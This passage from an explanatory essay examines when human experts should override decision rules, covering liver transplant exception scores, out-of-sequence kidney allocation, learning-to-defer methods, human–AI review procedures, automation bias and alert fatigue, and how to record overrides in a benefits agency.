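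The score works badly for some diseases. A patient with liver cancer may have fairly good blood tests, but the tumour can grow until a transplant would no longer help. A hospital can therefore ask for an exception score, which replaces the calculated one when it is higher. National policy sets the criteria for liver cancer and several other diagnoses. The hospital enters the required facts, such as the number and size of the tumours, and the computer system approves a request that meets the criteria.

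For any other request, the hospital explains in writing why the score understates the patient's need. The National Liver Review Board, made up of transplant specialists from around the country, has handled these requests since 2019. Each request goes to five randomly chosen reviewers, and four of them must approve it. If they miss the 21-day deadline, the patient receives the score the hospital asked for. The hospital can appeal a refusal and must renew an approved exception every three months.

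Most exception scores are set three points below the median score at which patients in the surrounding area receive a transplant. If that median is 28, the patient gets 25. This limits the size of the override and stops hospitals from competing by requesting ever higher scores. Patients with liver cancer usually also wait six months before the exception score takes effect.

The national board replaced 11 regional ones, which had applied different standards to similar patients. Listed grounds have been useful here because the network can correct them. Patients with the standard liver-cancer exception started with 29 points in 2002, but they received transplants so quickly that the network cut this to 24 in 2003 and 22 in 2005. Massie, Caffo and colleagues (2011) found in *MELD Exceptions and Rates of Waiting List Outcomes* that, even after those cuts, patients with exceptions did better on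 the waiting list than those without. Even a careful procedure can give too much weight to the people it makes exceptions for, because the patients they overtake have no say in the request.

### How kidney offers came to skip the list

When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available, a computer ranks the eligible patients. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, explain that the ranking depends mainly on waiting time, but also on how hard a patient is to match, how near the patient is, and whether the patient is a child. Experts therefore set much of the ranking rule, though it uses a learned index of how long the kidney is likely to last. An organ procurement organisation, the non-profit body that recovers organs in its area, contacts transplant hospitals in ranked order, and each hospital accepts or declines for its patient.

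The procurement organisation bypasses the list by offering the kidney out of order to a hospital that it thinks will take it. That hospital can then give the kidney to any of its suitable patients, whatever their rank. The hospitals that the procurement organisation skipped may never learn that a kidney was available. Procurement organisations used to do this only in emergencies, for example when a kidney had been outside the body for many hours and one hospital after another had refused it.

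Two changes seem to have made bypassing more common, according to earlier research cited in *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*. Federal regulators began to judge procurement organisations partly by how many of the organs they recover are transplanted. In 2021, allocation moved from fixed local areas to a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital, so each organisation had to deal with more hospitals. The paper also points out that transplant programmes sometimes start a bypass themselves by choosing a lower-ranked patient.

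Kidneys allocated out of sequence accounted for 342 transplants in 2020, or 2% of transplants from deceased donors, and 2,927 in 2023, or 16%. These figures come from research in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as summarised by the law firm Hooper Lundy in *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025). Yu and colleagues count 3,489 such transplants in 2023 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of transplants that year. Their 2023 count is probably higher because they also searched the free-text notes that staff enter under the code "other".

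### How early the bypasses began, and who gained

Most donors give two kidneys, which let Yu and colleagues compare kidneys from the same person. They found 4,313 donors whose first kidney had gone to a patient in the normal order while the second had bypassed the list. The donor's age, illnesses and cause of death therefore can't explain why only one of the kidneys left the normal process.

For these second kidneys, the bypass began at a median list position of 393 in 2020 and 28 in 2024. The number of procurement organisations bypassing the list for them rose from 15 to all 56 over the same period. A kidney is usually defined as hard to place once hospitals have declined it for the first 100 patients. An organisation that simply wanted a willing hospital could have tried the one that had just accepted the other kidney, but only 14.8% of second kidneys went there in 2024.

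| | Kidney that followed the list | Kidney that bypassed it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipients with a college degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Transplant before dialysis was needed | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Median hours the kidney spent in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |

The people who gained were therefore better off on average and had waited less time on dialysis. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* research also found that recipients of bypassed kidneys were more likely to have private insurance, less likely to need dialysis, and more likely to be Hispanic, though Yu and colleagues did not find this last difference. These differences could arise without anyone intending them if the hospitals that accept kidneys quickly tend to have wealthier patients, or if a hospital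 in a hurry calls the patient who can get there soonest.

Patients and transplanted kidneys survived about equally well in both groups. That is reassuring for the people who received the bypassed kidneys, but it does not justify putting them ahead of others.

The comparison is imperfect because one kidney can have a damaged artery or an awkward shape that its partner lacks, and the national data don't record this. The bypassed kidney was the right one in 58% of pairs, and surgeons often find right kidneys harder to implant because the vein is shorter, so some bypasses probably had a reason specific to one kidney. A hospital that has accepted one risky kidney may also hesitate to take a second. But this type of bypass became 17 times as common in four years, and it seems unlikely that these problems increased that much.

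### Whether bypassing saves kidneys

The procurement organisations argue that bypassing saves kidneys that would otherwise go to waste. In March 2025, their trade association, AOPO (2025), reported that hospitals had declined each rescued kidney more than 200 times on average. It also reported that 8,570 recovered kidneys had gone unused in 2023 after more than 26 million offers, about 3,000 each. It blamed federal policies that push procurement organisations to recover more organs while discouraging hospitals from accepting imperfect ones.

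Most bypasses could still have started early with that average, because a few kidneys with thousands of refusals would pull it up. Yu and colleagues found that in 2024 half of all bypasses had begun by position 29, and three quarters by position 88. But one hospital may have several patients near the top of the list, and a typical organisation had already tried about 10 hospitals before it bypassed the list. An experienced coordinator might reasonably see 10 refusals as a bad sign.

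The trend in unused kidneys doesn't settle whether bypassing saves kidneys. *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a web page from the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees transplantation, reports that more organs went unused as bypassing rose. But if organisations were recovering more kidneys from older and sicker donors, both numbers would have risen even if every bypass had saved a kidney.

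*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared the year to October 2025 with the year before. Bypasses fell from 20.2% to 16.8% of kidney transplants, and the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 69.7% to 72.0%. These more recent figures are somewhat harder for the organisations to explain, because one would expect waste to rise as bypasses fell if most bypasses had been saving kidneys.

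But bypassing fell mainly among the better kidneys and stayed at around 30% among the poorest, where the case for it is strongest. Organisations also recovered fewer kidneys in the second year. Regulators changed several policies at once, including the quality index itself, and He and colleagues warn against attributing the fall to any one of them. Most likely, some bypasses save kidneys and many of the early ones don't, but nobody has tested this by randomly choosing the kidneys for which organisations must follow the list.

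Few people in the field want to abolish bypassing. The surgeon Joel Adler, interviewed with his co-author Yu in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (2026), said there was very little debate that some rescue route is necessary. *Fixing a Mismatch*, written by clinicians, proposes giving older patients who live nearby priority for older kidneys. Many of the offers that now bypass the list would then follow it, without an override.

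### The federal response

On 21 February 2025, HRSA sent a directive about potentially widespread rule violations to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, the national body that writes allocation policy. Procurement organisations had relied on a clause that allows departures from the list to avoid wasting an organ. According to HRSA, that clause applies only to a transplant hospital that has received an organ and finds that the intended patient can't use it. The hospital must justify each case separately, and the clause doesn't let procurement organisations bypass anyone.

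HRSA gave the network until 31 March to produce a plan. It asked for audits of how staff used the code "other, specify", clearer codes for refusals, a public tool to show how often patients lose their place, and a definition of what counts as an offer. The definition mattered because some organisations were offering kidneys by personal phone and text message, where regulators could not see the offers.

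The OPTN's reply of 31 March 2025 set out a timetable that began with agreeing on a definition of a bypass. In June, HRSA (2025) accepted the network's definition, which counts the codes that staff enter when they skip a patient. The network maintained that some bypasses comply with policy, while HRSA repeated that the waste clause does not authorise them. A July memo from HRSA (2025) described a dashboard for monitoring individual organisations and the whole system. The dashboard appeared in August and showed that 15.2% of organ allocations in June had been out of sequence, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. In *AOOS Workgroup Update*, Wilkerson (2025), who chairs the network's working group, put the figure for all organs at about 1% in 2019 and 18% in 2024.

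The records behind such figures may be unreliable. HRSA's letter of 2 December 2025 described a practice called an open offer, in which a hospital accepts a kidney for one patient and then gives it to a backup patient instead. The procurement organisation typically then changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no". The final record therefore suggests that the hospital turned the kidney down, and doesn't show its decision to switch patients. HRSA also found answers that had changed from "yes" or "no" to "bypass", and from "no" to "yes". The final data keep only the latest answer, so researchers who rely on them may be miscounting bypasses.

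The network has meanwhile been working on a lawful fast route. In September 2025 its executive committee recommended extending a policy that permits trials of expedited placement until the end of 2026. According to the OPTN's board summary for that month (2025), the board would have to approve each trial, and the network would have to set a time limit and publish the protocol. The OPTN's summary for January 2026 described the working group's proposals as still conceptual. At the OPTN board's April 2026 meeting, Wilkerson reported that the policy work was advancing but said that implementing it would depend heavily on the network's computer systems and on timing.

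Procurement organisations remain under pressure. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026) reports that the Medicare agency's rule of 3 November 2026 still ranks them by performance and is expected to open 35 service areas to competition. The agency had also proposed defining a "medically complex" organ, but dropped the definition because commenters could not agree on what it should cover.

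### Liver exceptions and kidney bypasses compared

| | Liver exception | Kidney bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A listed diagnosis, or a written case that the score understates the patient's need | Usually the risk of waste, with no agreed threshold |
| Reviewer | The computer system for standard cases, otherwise five outside specialists | The procurement organisation itself |
| Timing | Before a particular liver is available, within 21 days | While a recovered kidney is deteriorating |
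| Record | The diagnosis, the hospital's evidence and the reviewers' decision | A code, often "other", which staff can change later |

A liver exception also goes to a named patient, and its reviewers have no particular liver to place, whereas a kidney bypass goes to a hospital, which then picks the patient. The organisation deciding on the bypass has a direct interest in the result, because a kidney that nobody accepts counts against its performance.

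The liver procedure would not work unchanged for kidneys, because a kidney can't wait 21 days for five specialists, or even a few hours without some harm. The poor records are less excusable, since writing down a reason takes little time. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out-of-Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026) studied transplants at the University of Wisconsin but had no standardised data on why kidneys had left the normal order, so even a receiving hospital may not be able to tell whether a bypass was justified.

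When there is no time to review each case, an organisation can agree on the grounds for an override beforehand and check the decisions afterwards. For instance, the transplant network could allow a bypass only after hospitals had declined a kidney for the first 100 patients, or after a set number of hours in cold storage, and name the hospitals that would receive the offer next. The 100-patient threshold on its own would have blocked more than three quarters of the bypasses in 2024. Some of those kidneys might have gone unused, and a trial in a few regions could show how many.

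## Choosing the cases and the information the expert sees

Experts can override a rule only in the cases they see, and only if they notice something wrong. The benefits agency's 20 reviewers could read all 10,000 applications quickly or a smaller number carefully. If they read fewer, the agency needs a way to choose which ones. It also has to decide whether reviewers see the rule's answer before they form their own, and how to keep them alert when most of the answers they check are right.

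### Passing on the cases the rule doubts

The simplest method is to send reviewers the cases in which the rule is least confident. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) credits this approach to C. K. Chow, who published papers on it in 1957 and 1970. Suppose that passing on a case always costs c, where a wrong decision costs 1. If the rule decides a case with confidence p, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p. It should therefore decide the case itself only if 1 − p is no more than c, which means

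decide if p ≥ 1 − c, otherwise pass the case on

If the penalty for passing a case to the expert is 0.3 times the penalty for an error, the rule decides every case in which it is at least 70% confident. This works only if the confidence is accurate, meaning that the rule is right in about 70% of the cases where it reports 70%.

Chow's rule also assumes that the loss from passing a case to an expert is the same for every case. That is reasonable if the expert always finds the right answer and the only loss is the expert's time. But experts make mistakes too, and they may make most of them in the same cases that are difficult for the learned rule.

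### Counting the expert's errors

David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel (2018) addressed this in *Predict Responsibly*, which introduced the term "learning to defer". They trained a system on a loss, meaning a measure of total error, that included the expert's mistakes as well as the model's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use the same framework and write the loss as

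L(h, r) = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 1) ]

Here x stands for the recorded facts, y for the correct answer, h(x) for the model's answer and m for the expert's. The function r(x) is 1 if the system defers to the expert and 0 if it doesn't. Each 1(…) equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and E means the average over all cases. The loss is therefore the share of cases that end in a wrong decision, whether the model or the expert made it.

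To minimize this loss, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right, given the recorded facts. The model's low confidence alone is not enough reason to defer. The table divides the agency's applicants into three groups, using invented figures that keep the learned rule's overall accuracy at 85%.

| Applicants | Number | Rule is right | Reviewers are right |
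|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 7,000 | 92% | 88% |
| Several employers | 2,000 | 75% | 85% |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 56% | 50% |

The rule's confidence is lowest for self-employed applicants, but reviewers do even worse than the rule with them, perhaps because they mistake a business's turnover for its owner's income. Reviewers do better with people who have several employers, because they can phone each firm.

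Suppose reviewers have time for 1,000 cases. If the agency sends them the 1,000 cases where the rule's confidence is lowest, they decide all the self-employed cases. They get 500 right where the rule would have got 560 right, and overall accuracy falls to 84.4%. If the agency sends 1,000 applicants with several employers instead, accuracy rises to 86.0%. If reviewers had time for all 2,000 applicants with several employers, accuracy would rise to 87.0%, even though reviewers would be right in only 83.6% of cases if they decided every case.

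The loss can also include the cost of the expert's time. Reviewers are ten percentage points more accurate than the rule for people with several employers, so deferring those cases is worthwhile only if reading one costs less than a tenth as much as a wrong decision. The team's current reviewers aren't suited to the self-employed cases, so the agency could train them to read business accounts or hire someone who already can.

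### Training a model to defer

A computer can't easily minimise this loss directly, because each case counts as either 0 or 1 and a small change to the model often makes no difference. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother loss that treats deferring as an extra possible answer. The model divides a total weight of 1 between the ordinary answers and "defer". For each past case, the loss is

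−log(weight on the correct answer) − 1(m = y) × log(weight on "defer")

The first part gets smaller as the model puts more weight on the correct answer. The second part, which applies only to cases the expert got right, gets smaller as the model puts more weight on deferring.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, each answer's weight becomes its probability divided by 1 + e, and the weight on deferring becomes e / (1 + e), where e is the expert's chance of being right. For an applicant with several employers, the weights would be 0.75/1.85 = 0.41 for the likelier answer, 0.14 for the other and 0.46 for deferring, so the system defers to the expert. For a self-employed applicant, they would be 0.37 for the likelier answer, 0.29 for the other and 0.33 for deferring, so the system gives its own answer.

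Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the same decisions as minimising the original one, a property called consistency. They argue that the loss used by Madras and colleagues is not consistent. The guarantee is less useful for simple models. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* describes a case, constructed by Long and Servedio (2013), in which a simple model trained with a consistent loss made errors that training with an inconsistent loss eliminated.

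An organisation could avoid the new loss by training one model to predict outcomes and another to predict when the expert will be right, then comparing the two. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this works when the models are flexible enough, but object that the first model is trained without regard to who will handle which cases. In their example, the model can only separate the answers with a straight line, and no single line works for both of the two groups of cases. A model trained on all the cases therefore does badly on both groups. If the expert can handle the larger group, it is better to fit the model to the smaller group alone.

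All these methods need past cases with both the expert's decision and the correct answer. The agency would have both only for cases that auditors had checked. It would also have to keep collecting such cases, since reviewers may get better or worse over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, a recent paper on such changes, still draws on Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

### Facts that confidence cannot reveal

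Suppose the rule refuses 100 applicants with identical records, each with 98% confidence. Of those refusals, 98 are correct, so its confidence is accurate. The other two applicants have letters showing that they lost a job last week. Because the rule calculates confidence from the recorded facts, no confidence threshold can separate these two from the rest. The broken leg in Meehl's example is also a fact missing from the records the rule uses.

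Learning to defer solves only part of this problem. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) points out that an expert with extra knowledge can beat even the best possible model of the recorded data. The system can learn that reviewers tend to do better with a certain kind of record, and their use of letters and phone calls will be part of the reason. But it must then defer either all 100 of these cases or none. If reviewers would get all 100 right, deferring them corrects two mistakes and takes 100 readings, which the agency may decide is too many.

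Applicants are the people most likely to know about a missing fact. In each refusal letter, the agency could list the facts the rule used and ask whether any are wrong or out of date, then send every case with a specific answer to a reviewer. This would miss people who don't reply, and they may be the ones in most difficulty. The agency could also send reviewers a random sample of confident refusals. Reviewing the sample would correct few mistakes by itself, but it would show how often decisive facts are missing from the record.

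### Showing the rule's answer before or after

A reviewer who sees the rule's answer first can concentrate on looking for anything that contradicts it. This saves time and helps when the record is too long to read in full, as it is for workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. But the answer may also shape how the reviewer reads everything else. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the rule's answer should prevent this.

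In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for abnormalities in X-rays with help from an AI system, which they saw either from the start or only after giving a provisional answer. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They found the AI less useful, but they were no slower overall.

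People who have committed to an answer therefore seem to resist good advice as well as bad. Deciding first will probably help if the rule often makes errors that the expert can recognise, but it may do harm if the rule is much better than the expert. The evidence comes from a small group doing one task, so an organisation would need to test both orders with its own staff.

Neither order guarantees that a person and a model will do better together than either would alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that tested people alone, an algorithm alone and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16 of them. A later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially on decision tasks.

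### The hybrid confirmation tree

Another option is never to show the first reviewer the rule's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose the following procedure:

1. A person and a machine judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

At least one person always approves the final decision, and overriding the machine takes two people who both disagree with it. If the first person and the machine make the same mistake, the procedure can't catch it, because no one looks at the case again.

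Let H be the chance that a person is right and M the chance that the machine is right. If all their errors are unrelated,

accuracy = HM + H(1 − M)H + (1 − H)MH

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. In the second, the machine is wrong and the second person sides with the first. In the third, the first person is wrong and the second sides with the machine. The average number of people needed per case is

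cost = 2 − [HM + (1 − H)(1 − M)]

If the agency's reviewers were right 80% of the time and its rule 85%, the procedure would be right in 91.2% of cases and need an average of 1.29 reviewers per case. A majority vote of three reviewers, with the third called in only when the first two disagree, would be right in 89.6% of cases and need an average of 2.32 reviewers per case.

Those figures are too optimistic, because reviewers and rules tend to find the same cases hard. Berger and colleagues measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If kappa is 0.4 between the first reviewer and the rule, and 0.5 between the two reviewers, the agency's accuracy under their model of related errors would be 83.9%, which is worse than the rule alone.

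Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on six existing data sets containing both human and machine judgements. They combined the recorded answers in every possible way to work out what the procedure would have decided.

| Task | Cases | People | Gain over a three-person vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 points |
| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 | 8.5 points |
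| Detecting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 points |
| Predicting rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 points |
| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 points |
| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 points |

The procedure was more accurate than the vote in all six and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also beat a vote of 15 people. But the machine alone was more accurate than the procedure in all six, including the rearrest data, where the machine was only slightly better than the people.

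Berger and colleagues recommend the procedure mainly for settings where law or public trust requires a person to approve each decision. It is a reasonable choice there, especially where it would replace double reading, which European guidelines recommend for mammograms. If the agency's reviewers now read each application once, the procedure would increase their work from 10,000 readings a year to 12,900, because it uses an average of 1.29 reviewers per case.

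The test also left out how people behave when they know about the arrangement. The second person might guess that the first had disagreed with the machine, and the first might take less care because someone else will settle disagreements. Only the skin-cancer judgements came from specialists, while the rearrest predictions, for example, came from online workers.

One advantage is that an organisation can adjust the rule to avoid the worse kind of error. If wrongful refusals are worse, the agency could have the rule recommend a grant even when the applicant is less likely to qualify. At the extreme, the rule would always recommend a grant, and the agency would refuse an applicant only if two reviewers separately favoured refusal.

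### Arbitrary scores in college admissions

A score can mislead reviewers even when it comes from a model as good as any other, because equally accurate models may disagree about many individuals. A person's score therefore depends partly on which model the organisation happened to choose. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this arbitrary variation affects reviewers' decisions.

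The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. Lee and colleagues built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. They used the same method for both but trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, and the researchers randomly chose which model it came from. The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants (73.2%), so the random choice changed the score officers saw only for that group.

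Applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when the expert saw the higher of the two scores (standard error 0.33), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. It was also close to zero among applicants to whom at least one model gave a 9 or 10.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but small differences matter because the university rejects nearly everyone. Among applicants whose scores differed, it admitted about 4.0% of those shown with the lower score and 4.4% of those shown with the higher one. Lee and colleagues can rule out effects of more than about one percentage point, but an effect of that size would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

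The result also has two possible explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but treated a difference of a point or two as unimportant. The second would be more reassuring, because officers who ignore scores would also miss any useful information in them.

The university had told officers to use the score as a rough guide to where to focus and set no cut-off. They also had essays and recommendation letters to read. A label such as "mandatory screen-in" would probably have more influence, as it did at the child-welfare hotline. So a benefits agency that shows reviewers a decision to refuse, rather than a score, shouldn't assume that review will remove arbitrary differences between models.

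### Designing recommendations around how people respond

Designers usually build recommendations as if people would always follow them. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that designers should consider what people already know and when they are likely to listen. They tested this in an online game in which 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants and could earn a bonus for a correct decision.

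Players knew which job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All applicants for engineering jobs were good, compared with 60% of those for sales and 40% for communications. Someone who made perfect use of either the job or the personality type alone would have been right 76% of the time.

The researchers randomly gave each player one of four algorithms or no advice. The predictive algorithm recommended hiring when at least half of all applicants with that personality type were good. The complementary algorithm left engineers out of this calculation, because players could already tell that engineers were good. Its recommendations differed only for type E, which it advised against hiring. The other two algorithms were versions of these two that gave no recommendation when the player's own knowledge was likely to be enough to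 decide.

| Advice | Correct decisions | Departures from advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Predictive, sometimes silent | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary, sometimes silent | 80.1% | 28.2% |

On its own, the complementary algorithm was worse than the predictive one because it would have turned away good engineers. Players made better decisions with it because they overrode it for engineers and mostly followed it otherwise. They overrode it more often than they overrode the predictive one, so in this case a higher override rate was a sign that the system was working as intended.

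A perfectly rational player would have done best with the last algorithm in the table, but real players did no better with it than with the simpler complementary one, and possibly slightly worse. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that complexity itself makes advice less useful. Of the 961 players who received advice, 376 got at least one question wrong about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits were clearer among those who answered correctly.

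The game was unusually favourable to this approach. The designers knew exactly what players could see, and the players had a chart showing how job and personality type determined whether an applicant was good. A benefits agency doesn't know everything its reviewers notice, so it would have to use their unaided decisions to infer where they need help.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose a method for this, which they call learning from mistakes. The agency would first record what reviewers decide without a recommendation and have auditors find the right answers. Then, for each type of record, it would advise a grant if enough of the reviewers' refusals were wrong, advise a refusal if enough of their grants were wrong, and otherwise give no advice. The threshold in each case is the break-even hit rate. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful grant, the threshold is 25% for refusals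 and 75% for grants.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that their method gives the best guaranteed result if two assumptions about people hold. People must be at least as likely to accept advice when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would be right, and their decisions without a recommendation must not get worse once the system exists. The first assumption seems doubtful for the low-skill bail judges, whose departures from a tool's advice were often mistaken. If people are worse at choosing when to accept advice, McLaughlin and Spiess advise making fewer recommendations.

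### Too many warnings

Hospital doctors have long overridden computers many times a day. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unsuitable dose. These warnings usually come from rules set by experts, and the doctor can dismiss them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

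Many of those overrides are sensible. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) covers 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them, and the researchers judged 53% of the overrides in their sample appropriate. That share ranged from 92% for allergy warnings to 12% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function. The doctors had apparently got used to dismissing warnings, including kidney warnings that were mostly worth following.

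Repetition seems to be part of the cause. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, a study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. Patients with many reminders probably differ from other patients, so the number of reminders may not account for the whole drop.

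An obvious remedy is to interrupt doctors only for serious dangers. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that displayed warnings differently according to their severity with one that displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately severe warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital did not allow doctors to override those, so the 100% does not measure their attention.

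Removing the override can also hurt patients. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (2010), Strom and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a warning that almost completely blocked orders for the blood thinner warfarin alongside a common antibiotic. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these warnings, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. Such a block suits only combinations that are almost never right.

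The benefits agency would face the same problem if it flagged every application with an unusual feature. It could record how often reviewers change a decision after each type of flag, and have auditors check a sample of the flags that reviewers dismissed. If reviewers nearly always dismiss a type of flag and are rarely wrong to do so, the agency should remove it. If they are often wrong, as with the kidney warnings, the agency should keep the flag and make it harder to overlook.

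### Accepting wrong answers

Experts dismiss drug alerts too easily, but they can also accept a computer's mistakes, as the radiologists did with simulated mammogram suggestions. Qazi and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a chatbot in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*. In their randomised trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with a chatbot's advice. Doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, so general warnings about its mistakes are probably not enough, although the European Union's AI Act puts some emphasis on awareness of automation bias.

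People may also fail to intervene when it matters most. Lee and colleagues cite an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) in which participants could adjust an algorithm's recommendations but were less likely to adjust the least accurate ones.

Errors are harder to spot when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who checks a long run of correct refusals faces a similar task, so better selection of cases should help keep reviewers attentive as well as save time.

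Practice cases with known errors are a promising remedy. In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 engineering students ran a simulated industrial process with an automated diagnosis system. Students who had seen the system fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but this did not reliably stop them from following a wrong one. None of these experiments followed professionals over months of ordinary work.

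The agency could mix audited cases with wrong answers into each reviewer's queue and tell the reviewer soon afterwards whether they caught the error. Reviewers should know that the agency does this, and the software must prevent a practice case from affecting a real applicant.

Making people think before they see the answer can also reduce automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways to do this with 199 people, such as asking for a decision first or making them wait for the AI's suggestion. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these measures than with explanations. But participants liked these measures least, and those who already enjoyed effortful thinking benefited most. An agency that adopts such a measure should expect complaints, and some reviewers may click through it.

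### Losing the skill to disagree

Even attentive reviewers need to be able to do the task themselves. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that regular use of AI weakens this ability. Four centres in Poland introduced a system that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during a colonoscopy. The centres used it in only some examinations, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

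In colonoscopies done without AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they began using an AI detection system and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the system's marks and looked less carefully without them.

The study can't establish this, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it in the first period. Since these systems usually increase detection, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well. The study is a good reason to watch for loss of skill, but it can't reliably show how large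 the loss might be.

The risk may be greater for people who learn the job after the rule is in use, unlike the hotline workers who noticed faulty scores. A new benefits reviewer who has only checked the rule's answers might not know what an unusual application looks like.

The most direct precaution is to have reviewers decide some cases without seeing the rule's answer. The hybrid confirmation tree does this for every case, and an agency with less time could do it for one in twenty. Nobody seems to have tested how much unaided practice is enough. The agency could find out by having auditors check those cases and tracking whether reviewers' accuracy on them falls over the years.

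## Recording overrides and assigning responsibility

Suppose an auditor opens the cleaner's file two years after the benefits agency overrode the rule and granted her claim. The agency has since updated the model, someone has corrected her wage record, and the reviewer has left. Unless the reviewer recorded the basis for the decision, the auditor can only guess whether it was sound. A good record also helps determine who should be held responsible for a bad decision, because the person who signed it may have had little control over the rule, the workload or the information shown on screen.

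### What the record should contain

A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, separates the control that a policy promises from the mechanism that makes it work and the evidence that it worked in a given case. The commentary points out that an approval record may show that somebody approved an output without showing what that person could see or why they accepted it. The agency's record for the cleaner could look like this:

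| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule and version | Income-risk model 3.2, refuse above 50% |
| Inputs and output | Wages from two cleaning firms and the other recorded facts; 62% risk, refuse |
| What the reviewer saw | Application, wage record, letter from one firm |
| Decision before seeing the output | Grant, if the firm confirms the letter |
| Decision after seeing the output | Grant |
| Ground | A recorded fact is wrong |
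| Private information | One job ended in March; the firm's payroll office confirmed this by phone |
| Approver | Supervisor, who read the letter and the note of the call |
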